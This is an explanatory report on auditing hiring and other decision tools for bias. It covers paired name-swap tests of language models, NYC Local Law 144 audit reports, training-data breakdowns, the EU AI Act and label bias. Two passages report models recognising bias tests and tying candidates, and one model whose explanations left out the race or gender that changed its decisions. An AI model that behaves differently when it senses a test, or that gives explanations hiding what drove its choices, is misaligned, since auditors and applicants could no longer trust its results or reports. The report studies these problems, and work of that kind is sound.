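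A single pair proves little, because a language model can rate the same file differently on different runs. This noise was around half a point on the five-point scale, according to the supplement to the published version of the study. If noise were the only source of variation, the difference between two ratings would typically vary by about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2). The average over 801 pairs would vary by 0.025 points (0.7 / √801), so a gap of 0.1 would stand out. A tester with only a few applications can reduce the noise by running each version many times, but will learn only how the system treats those people.

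For yes-or-no decisions, the tester counts the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back fictitious candidates for real jobs, using 24,024 pairs for each model. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both versions the same answer in 94% of pairs. It called back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of these 1,396 split decisions would be equally likely to favor either candidate, and the larger count would rarely exceed about 735.

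The tester decides which version gets which name, and nothing else differs. A gap too large to be due to chance therefore shows that the signal influenced the result. This is much better evidence of direct discrimination than a gap in selection rates, which could have many causes. But it doesn't show how many real applicants lost out, since that depends on who applies and how close they are to the cut-off. If there is no gap, the tester can conclude only that this signal, in this system and with these instructions, had no average effect large enough to detect.

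### Results that point in different directions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the company's Claude 2.0 model 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They asked each question about every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. The model was more likely to give a favourable answer for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60. Race affected the answers much less when a name signalled it than when the prompt stated it.

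*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found the opposite racial pattern in a different technology, embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. The study tested three of these models with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. The software significantly favoured white-sounding names in 85.1% of tests and Black-sounding names in 8.6%.

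However, the white-sounding names were more common in ordinary text, roughly in proportion to the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used names that were equally common, the software favoured Black-sounding names in 51.9% of tests and white-sounding names in 22.2%. The matched names are better for finding out whether the software responds to race itself, though the original names are arguably better for predicting what would happen to real applicants, whose names differ in frequency.

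Most later studies of chatbot-style models find small gaps that favour women and minorities. The published version of the Texas study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reports this pattern, and its supplement shows that the resulting hiring rates differ by a few percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' test, each of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.0 points.

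Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias reversed its direction between 2023 and 2024. The evidence for this date is weak, because their panel had only one model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, already favoured women and non-white people.

Some later studies are also exceptions. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job postings and found that most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, a pattern that separate averages for race and gender could hide.

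Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 résumés into 12 versions each and asked five older or smaller models to estimate a salary. The average estimate for men was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and the role it was told to play. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers then varied the wording and the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately on 300 résumés, with four models in two roles. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the male name line clearly did so in only four. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The original 0.98% to 2.82% difference therefore overstates the response to gender alone.

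The most recent models in these studies showed the least bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, and its interval included zero.

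### Why the details of the test matter

Some of these conflicts arise because researchers ask models to do different things. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries. Lukk tested 14 models on requests for financial help. The models favoured minorities when rating requests one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, so it may depend on Lukk's materials or on whether ties are allowed, as they were in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests.

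The job context can matter even more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés and instructions not to discriminate, and at first found almost no bias. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o and two other leading models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

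The explanations did not help reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Results can also differ between closely related models. In Gao and colleagues' test, a small Llama model had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while a larger one had no clear gap. An employer therefore needs a test of the exact model version, instructions and job information it uses, and a new test when any of them changes. A supplier's test of the underlying model is weak evidence about the finished tool.

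### Signals that carry other information

Besides group membership, a name can suggest a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that the names in such tests also reflect social class. If a model marks down a Black-sounding name, it may be responding partly to the class it associates with that name. Using many names guards against one unusual name skewing the result, but it does not help if the whole set suggests a poorer background.

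Other signals of the same group can produce different results, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes that the signals are not interchangeable. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges even when the résumés had no names, a bias that a test changing only names would miss.

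Some traits are hard to change on their own. If a tester changes an applicant's age from 30 to 60 but leaves eight years of work experience, the older version has an unexplained gap of three decades. If the tester adds thirty years of experience, the two versions no longer have the same qualifications. Résumés rarely state a disability, but a tester can signal one by adding an award connected with disability. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which such awards lowered a résumé's ranking by GPT-4, even though an award should normally help.

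Tests of age bias can also disagree. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten models. A forced-choice hiring test showed a preference for younger candidates, while another forced-choice test showed the opposite.

A version with no name can help interpret a gap between groups, because it shows whether one group is scored lower than it would be without a name or the other is scored higher. It can also reveal effects that a comparison between groups would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

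### When the model recognises the test

A request to rank four applications that are identical except for the name looks like a test of discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in a separate session what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without being offered that answer. The models also ranked the four candidates equally every time.

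The ties could mask a preference, but a tie is also the correct answer for identical applications. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and identified those requests as bias tests just as often. The ties therefore don't show how a model would rank candidates who really differ.

A tester can disguise the comparison by giving each candidate in a request a different background. Across many requests, the tester rotates the names so that each group gets the strong and weak backgrounds equally often. Lukk did this when asking models to divide $10,000 between people who needed help. Racial gaps averaged $36 when the requests differed only in names and $121 in the disguised test. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear racial gap in their disguised hiring test, even though the models' responses rarely mentioned, unprompted, that it was a bias test.

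### How a biased tool can pass

An average gap of zero can hide large effects on individuals. If changing the name helps 500 applicants and harms another 500, the average gap is zero, even though the name changed 1,000 results. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Names had little effect on the facts in the summaries but did affect the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, those decisions were unstable in both directions, which an ordinary audit might miss. A report should therefore give the number of decisions that changed in each direction, as well as the average.

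A test may also be too insensitive to find a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by adding biases of known size to the results. It reliably detected the larger biases, but not ones as small as the effects researchers disagree about.

Even a perfectly sensitive paired test would miss indirect discrimination. The invented hiring tool scores applicants only on career gaps, and an applicant from group B who took two years off still has that gap under a group A name. If a tester changed the name on all 1,000 applications, no score would change, and the tool would pass the test even though its impact ratio is 0.70.

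The tester could instead make pairs that differ only in the career gap, to reveal the penalty for having one. But the tester would first have to suspect that career gaps lower the score, and also know that they are more common in group B. The recruiter who chooses among applicants with the same score needs a separate test, because a recruiter who reads the applications may see the names.

Hiding names from a language model creates the same difficulty. The model will pass any test that changes only names, but Gaebler and colleagues warn that this offers "limited assurances", because other details can reveal a person's group. In the Texas applications, software could still predict race and gender accurately after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs. Removing these signs also barely changed the impact ratios. Among the real applicants, almost all of the 11 models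 would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, even though the paired tests showed only modest effects. Some of those disparities may reflect real differences in qualifications, which a paired test deliberately leaves out.

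## What a fairness testing report should contain

A fairness testing report should give people who did not run the test enough detail to judge how strong the evidence is. An applicant, a judge or an employer buying software usually sees only the report, and an impact ratio of 0.70 can be strong evidence or nearly worthless depending on which tool the tester examined and whose records they used.

Published reports from New York City can be compared with that standard. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require published bias audits of hiring tools. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 has complied with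 it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every such audit they could find from July 2023, when the city began enforcing the law, to early November 2024. There were 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. In an earlier study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit.

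The law requires some of what a reader needs to know and leaves out the rest.

| A report should give | What Local Law 144 requires in the published summary |
|---|---|
| System version and dates | Dates of the audit and of first use, but no version number |
| The decision and hiring stage tested | Nothing explicit |
| Whose data, and from when | The source of the data, but not explicitly the period |
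| Definitions of the groups | Federal categories of sex and of race or ethnicity |
| Counts as well as rates | The number of applicants in each group |
| People whose group is unknown | Their number, but not how many advanced |
| Several measures, with intervals | One measure, without intervals |
| Combinations of characteristics | Sex combined with race or ethnicity |
| The cut-off used in practice | Nothing |
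| Who tested and who paid | Nothing, though the auditor must be independent |
| What changed afterwards | Nothing |

### Which tool and which decision

A test result holds only for the version tested, so a report without a version number and a date may describe a tool that nobody uses any more. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. When they compared reports from 2023 and 2024, they often could not tell whether a ratio had moved because the tool had changed.

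The report should also define "selected". Two of the audited tools were used to detect signs of cheating in coding tests, so a high selection rate was bad for a group. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

It matters which hiring stage a report covers, because a later stage can look fair when an earlier one is not. In the running example, 300 people from group A and 140 from group B get past the hiring tool. Suppose a second tool then scores their interviews and picks half of each group. A report on that tool alone would give an impact ratio of 1.00. From application to offer, the selection rates are 25% for group A and 17.5% for group B, so the ratio is still 0.70.

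### Whose records the tester used

The city distinguishes historical data, which come from real use of the tool, from test data, which are any other data. An auditor may use test data only when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, and they could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

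Some of the test data had little or no connection with the tool. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are about equal across groups no matter how the real tool behaves, so such an audit can't reveal bias. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. The law requires the summary to explain how the auditor obtained test data, and a reader should check that explanation first.

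Historical data can also mislead, because the city allows auditors to pool records from many employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. They also found "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. For example, reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same analyses. The pooling rule would allow this, but readers could mistake the reports for four separate pieces of evidence.

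Pooling results across jobs can also hide real disparities. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring software, described a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose the model advances 60% of group B and 40% of group A in the warehouse, and the reverse in finance, with each group's applicants split equally between the two jobs. Both groups then have a pooled rate of 50%, so the ratio between them is 1.00, but in each job one group advances at two-thirds of the other's rate.

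*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in practice. It used records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold for a disparity. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed a disparity against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

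US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact separately for each job, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's worked example may mislead auditors because it pools a supplier's records from several employers. But pooling helps when an employer or position has too few applicants to test alone. A report can give the pooled figure alongside separate results for each job with enough applicants to test, and show how much of the data came from the employer that published the report.

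### Who is in each group, and how many

Local Law 144 covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, using the categories employers already use in reports to the federal government. It leaves out age and disability, and Gerchick and colleagues found that almost no auditor went further than the law required. A report should also name its comparison group. The city defines the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because the auditor had compared against a different group.

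The city's worked example of a résumé screener shows why counts have to accompany rates. Native American women have an impact ratio of 0.789, just below four-fifths, but the tool selected 7 of only 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The example also shows the value of combining characteristics such as race and sex. The ratio for Black men is 0.81, although no racial group as a whole has a ratio below 0.84.

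Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary gives the number of people, their rate and a reason for the omission. This rule is meant to keep out noisy results, but noise depends more on the number of people in a group than on their share of the data. Two percent of 1,000 applicants is 20 people, too few for a useful test, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 people, which is plenty. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, employers omitted 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. Publishing the ratio with a confidence interval would show readers how uncertain it is without leaving the group out.

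### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, or are never asked. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and several audits left out far more people than they included. Bommasani and colleagues had no record of race for about 60% of their applicants.

Suppose the running example had, besides its original 1,000 applicants, another 200 who did not state their group, and that 100 of these advanced. An auditor who leaves out the 200 will still report a ratio of 0.70, but the true ratio depends on which of them belong to group A and which to group B.

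| Who the 200 people are | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 advanced are from A, the 100 rejected from B | 400/700 = 57.1% | 140/500 = 28% | 0.49 |
| All are from A | 400/800 = 50% | 140/400 = 35% | 0.70 |
| 120 are from A and 80 from B, and half of each advanced | 360/720 = 50% | 180/480 = 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All are from B | 300/600 = 50% | 240/600 = 40% | 0.80 |
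| The 100 rejected are from A, the 100 advanced from B | 300/700 = 42.9% | 240/500 = 48% | 1.12 |

Group B's chance of advancing may therefore have been anywhere from about half of group A's to slightly higher. The extremes are improbable because they require that, among people who withheld their group, everyone who advanced came from one group and everyone who failed came from the other. The middle rows are more believable. But the records alone cannot rule out the extremes, and people's reasons for withholding their group may be connected with their chances of advancing. For instance, someone who expects discrimination may be more inclined to leave the question blank.

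This range will narrow if a larger share of applicants disclose their group. Unlike a confidence interval, it won't narrow as more people apply if a sixth of them still withhold their group. If only 20 applicants withheld their group and 10 of them advanced, the figure would lie between 0.67 and 0.74, so the tool would fall short of four-fifths whichever groups they belonged to. A tester can sometimes also estimate people's groups from their names and addresses, but this introduces errors of its own.

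Knowing how many of the undisclosed applicants advanced can also help. If only 10 of the 200 had advanced, group B's relative rate could be at most 0.96, so the tester would know that group B was behind whichever groups those 200 belonged to. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of people in the unknown category but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, together with the range.

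They had to calculate their own ranges without that second number. For each group in turn, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to it and that the tool had selected either none or all of them, while the other groups' rates stayed the same. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom were selected, and x people have missing information, the group's selection rate must lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). For group B, these limits are 140/600 and 340/600, or 0.47 and 1.13 times group A's rate.

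On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8, although most of the published figures were above it. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing people were divided between groups in the same way as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages show how often a tool could fall below 0.8 despite a published figure above it, not how many tools actually do.

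### The cut-off, the median and other measures

For tools that only produce a score, the city requires a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median score of all applicants tested. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's. Using the median lets an auditor test a tool at a single point even when its customers use different cut-offs, but few employers advance exactly half of their applicants.

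Suppose a tool scores 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 are from group A, the selection rates are 12.5% and 6.25%, and the ratio is 0.50. A ratio calculated at the median can also exaggerate a disparity if the employer screens out only the lowest scorers and the groups differ mainly in the middle of the range.

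The calculation fails for the invented hiring tool. The tool produces only two scores, one for people with a career gap and a higher one for the 680 people without one. The median is the higher score, so nobody scores above it and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

A report should give results at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and at several others in case the employer changes it. Some of the New York reports showed results at more than one cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

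Reporting results at more cut-offs does not make up for the lack of other measures. The law does not require true positive rates or paired tests, either of which can reveal bias that selection rates miss. It also does not require a confidence interval for the one comparison it demands, which would show how uncertain the result is for a small group. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, but there are only 12 of them.

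### Who tested, who paid and who published

The city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who is employed by, or has a financial interest in, its supplier or an employer that uses it. But employers and suppliers still choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please them. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. They could not find an auditor's name in 3.4% of the audits.

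A report should say who paid for the test, who chose the data and the analysis, and whether anyone other than the researchers could block publication. A company that pays for a test can affect its result without anyone falsifying data. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published figures that raised no concern under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the records the same way, and found the disparities only when they analyzed each position separately. Their agreement with the company prevented it from editing or vetoing the research.

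Selective publication of reports can also distort the overall picture. Wright and colleagues found nine impact ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the reports they read, or 2.3%. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 40% of audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

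Both studies could examine only what employers chose to post. In interviews for related research, people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Nobody else can check these recollections against the clients' data, but they fit the incentives. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue.

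A good report ends with what the employer did about the results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend naming the people who reviewed them and explaining how the company decides whether to update a tool. After a tool is changed, readers need both the old report and a new one to see whether the results improved. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some had replaced the old reports at the same web address.

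### Missing reports and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues looked for reports as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites for up to half an hour each. They found the 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about automated screening. The sample was mainly companies that hire graduates of one university, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

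The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including people's judgements. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding the results.

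The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

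The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of published audits and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The lack of evidence is a weak defence when the department relies on complaints and applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them.

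The department's approach may be changing. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and had made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Another city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, requires a public study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Even poor public audits have some value. Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making more information available about hiring tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law. After public comments, the city added to its final rule a requirement to publish the number of people in the unknown category. Without that number, Gerchick and colleagues could not have calculated how far the ratios might shift. Outsiders can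 find the faults in a bad report if it contains the counts, but not those in a supplier's private assurance.

Employers and applicants may mistake a published audit for proof that a tool is fair. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every report, old and new, in one public place. This would make reports easier to find and harder to replace quietly, but employers would still decide which tools need an audit unless the law also took that decision away from them.

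## What a demographic breakdown of training data shows

Suppose the developers of the hiring tool trained it on the employer's last 10,000 applications, with the recruiters' past decisions as the label. A demographic breakdown of those records would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of all records | 80% | 20% |
| Share of current applicants | 60% | 40% |
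| Labelled "hired" | 2,400 | 200 |
| Labelled "not hired" | 5,600 | 1,800 |
| Share labelled "hired" | 30% | 10% |

In the table, group B makes up 20% of the records but 40% of the people the tool now screens, so the model may have learned less about its members. Recruiters also hired group B's applicants at a third of the rate of group A's, and the model may have learned to reproduce that gap. Collecting more records from group B could fix the shortage, but it would not change the recruiters' past decisions.

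### What the table should contain

| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Source and period of the records | Old records, or another employer's, may not resemble today's applicants |
| Number of people in each group and combination of groups | A group can be large overall while its older women are scarce |
| Population for comparison | A 20% share may be too low for one job and about right for another |
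| Number of people with each label, by group | Totals hide differences in past outcomes |
| Missing information, by group | The model may know less about some people than others |
| Who assigned people to groups | Guesses can hide or exaggerate a difference |
| Who or what assigned the labels | A label may record an opinion or a rough substitute |

Developers often publish only the total for each group, but the counts by label matter at least as much. The hiring tool's developers have 2,000 records from group B, but only 200 are of successful applicants. If 100 of the 2,000 came from people over 55, and recruiters hired 10% of them, the model would have ten examples of successful group B applicants over 55 to learn from.

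The comparison population should be the people the employer will use the system on. National census figures would be a poor benchmark for a job that requires a nursing licence. Current applicants are usually a better benchmark, but they can also be a misleading one if past rejections have discouraged some people from applying.

The best-known model for this kind of document is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. A datasheet has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The questions cover what larger population the records came from, whether the sample represents it, what information is missing and why, and when the data were collected. If the dataset identifies groups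 by age or gender, its creators should explain how and give each group's share.

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet's questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process because they wanted dataset creators to think about the answers before collecting any data. The datasheet has remained a standard, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without one. But full datasheets take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides them for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter format for the rest.

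A datasheet can also leave out the most revealing figures in the hiring example. Its questions cover groups and labels separately, so a developer could answer them all without disclosing that recruiters hired 30% of one group and 10% of the other. Another format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, suits this purpose better because it covers how variables are distributed together as well as individually.

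*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, which drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries. Under these recommendations, creators of a dataset should explain their choice of categories, name any groups they know are absent, and give the share of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". They should also report whether information is missing more often for some groups, such as people who can't afford to travel to hospital appointments and so will have gaps in their medical records.

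According to the recommendations, people should state their own group wherever possible. A clerk who guessed from names instead might wrongly move a tenth of group A's people (800) into group B. If recruiters had hired 30% of those 800, group B's hiring rate would appear as 15.7% rather than 10%, and the difference between the groups would look smaller than it was.

The accuracy of even a complete document depends on the honesty and care of the people who wrote it. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. A reader who needs proof has to see the records or rely on someone independent who has seen them.

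### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for hiring and for judging whether people can repay a loan. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and place the developer intends the system for.

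Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep track of where their data came from and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate steps against any they find, and identify gaps in the data. The article doesn't require a minimum share for any group, equal numbers across groups, or publication of a breakdown. Under Article 13, a system's instructions must include information about its training data only "when appropriate".

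These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 will be covered only if somebody substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may never have to meet Article 10 for that tool.

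### Too few examples

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to about a third of the time. The study measured the programs' results and did not examine the companies' training data, though it is often cited as evidence that such data was unrepresentative.

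Later events made that explanation more plausible. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that the companies collected more data on the groups their programs had served badly, which reduced errors and often raised overall accuracy too. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the companies may have changed other parts of the software at the same time. Face recognition, a related task, has since improved a great deal, but unevenly, as the tests of British police software showed.

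A controlled experiment gives better evidence because researchers can change the mix of people and hold other things constant. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained software to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Their training sets were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% female, with the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and tested each model on men and women separately.

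The study measured the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random one without it. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training data, the average result for that sex was significantly worse than with equal numbers. Balancing the data did not clearly worsen results for either sex, since balanced models did about as well on men as models trained only on men, and the same was true for women.

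Rolf and colleagues express the effect of group size in a formula. If a training set has n records, of which n_g come from group g, the model's error for that group is roughly:

error = σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

1. The term σ²/n_g^p shrinks as the developer adds records from the group itself. If p is ½, four times as many records halve it.
2. The term τ²/n^q shrinks as the developer adds records from anybody, because some patterns are common to all groups.
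3. The last term, δ, is error that no number of extra records will remove, for instance because the features reveal too little about the outcome.

The constants can differ between groups, and a breakdown gives only n_g and n, so it can't show how much a shortage matters. For group B, 2,000 records may be plenty if σ² is small, but even 200,000 won't be enough if δ is large.

The formula also shows why matching the population's proportions isn't always best. Suppose a developer can collect only a fixed number of records and wants the lowest average error across all applicants, and the formula's constants are the same for every group. Each group's ideal share of the records is then proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(1 + p). If p is ½, group B, which makes up 40% of applicants, should have about 43% of the records. The smaller group gets slightly more than its population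 share because an extra record reduces a group's error more when the group has fewer records.

A developer who can't collect more data can give each record from the smaller group more weight. Rolf and colleagues found that this can help, but less than having a suitable mix from the start. Counting group B's 200 successful applicants four times adds no new people and magnifies anything unusual about those 200. But targeting a group for more data can mean more surveillance of its members or collection without proper consent.

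### Labels that measure the wrong thing

More records will not help if the label is a poor measure of what the developer wants to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Alderman and colleagues explain that health services had historically spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

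Obermeyer's team found that Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score at which patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the algorithm had treated equally ill patients alike, the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

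Counting patients by race would not have revealed this disparity, even if the data had contained equal numbers of Black and white patients. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so testing it against its own label, cost, would have shown little wrong. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined cost with health, the disparity fell by 84%.

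Labels can also contain simple errors. In the two public X-ray collections that Larrazabal and colleagues used, software had derived the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues write in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) that such software could misread "no change from previous" as "no finding" and so label a sick patient healthy. The mistake is most likely for patients with many X-rays, and one patient had 184. When Weng and colleagues used only one image per patient and preferred images labelled with a disease, the models' results improved considerably, which suggests that many "no finding" labels were false.

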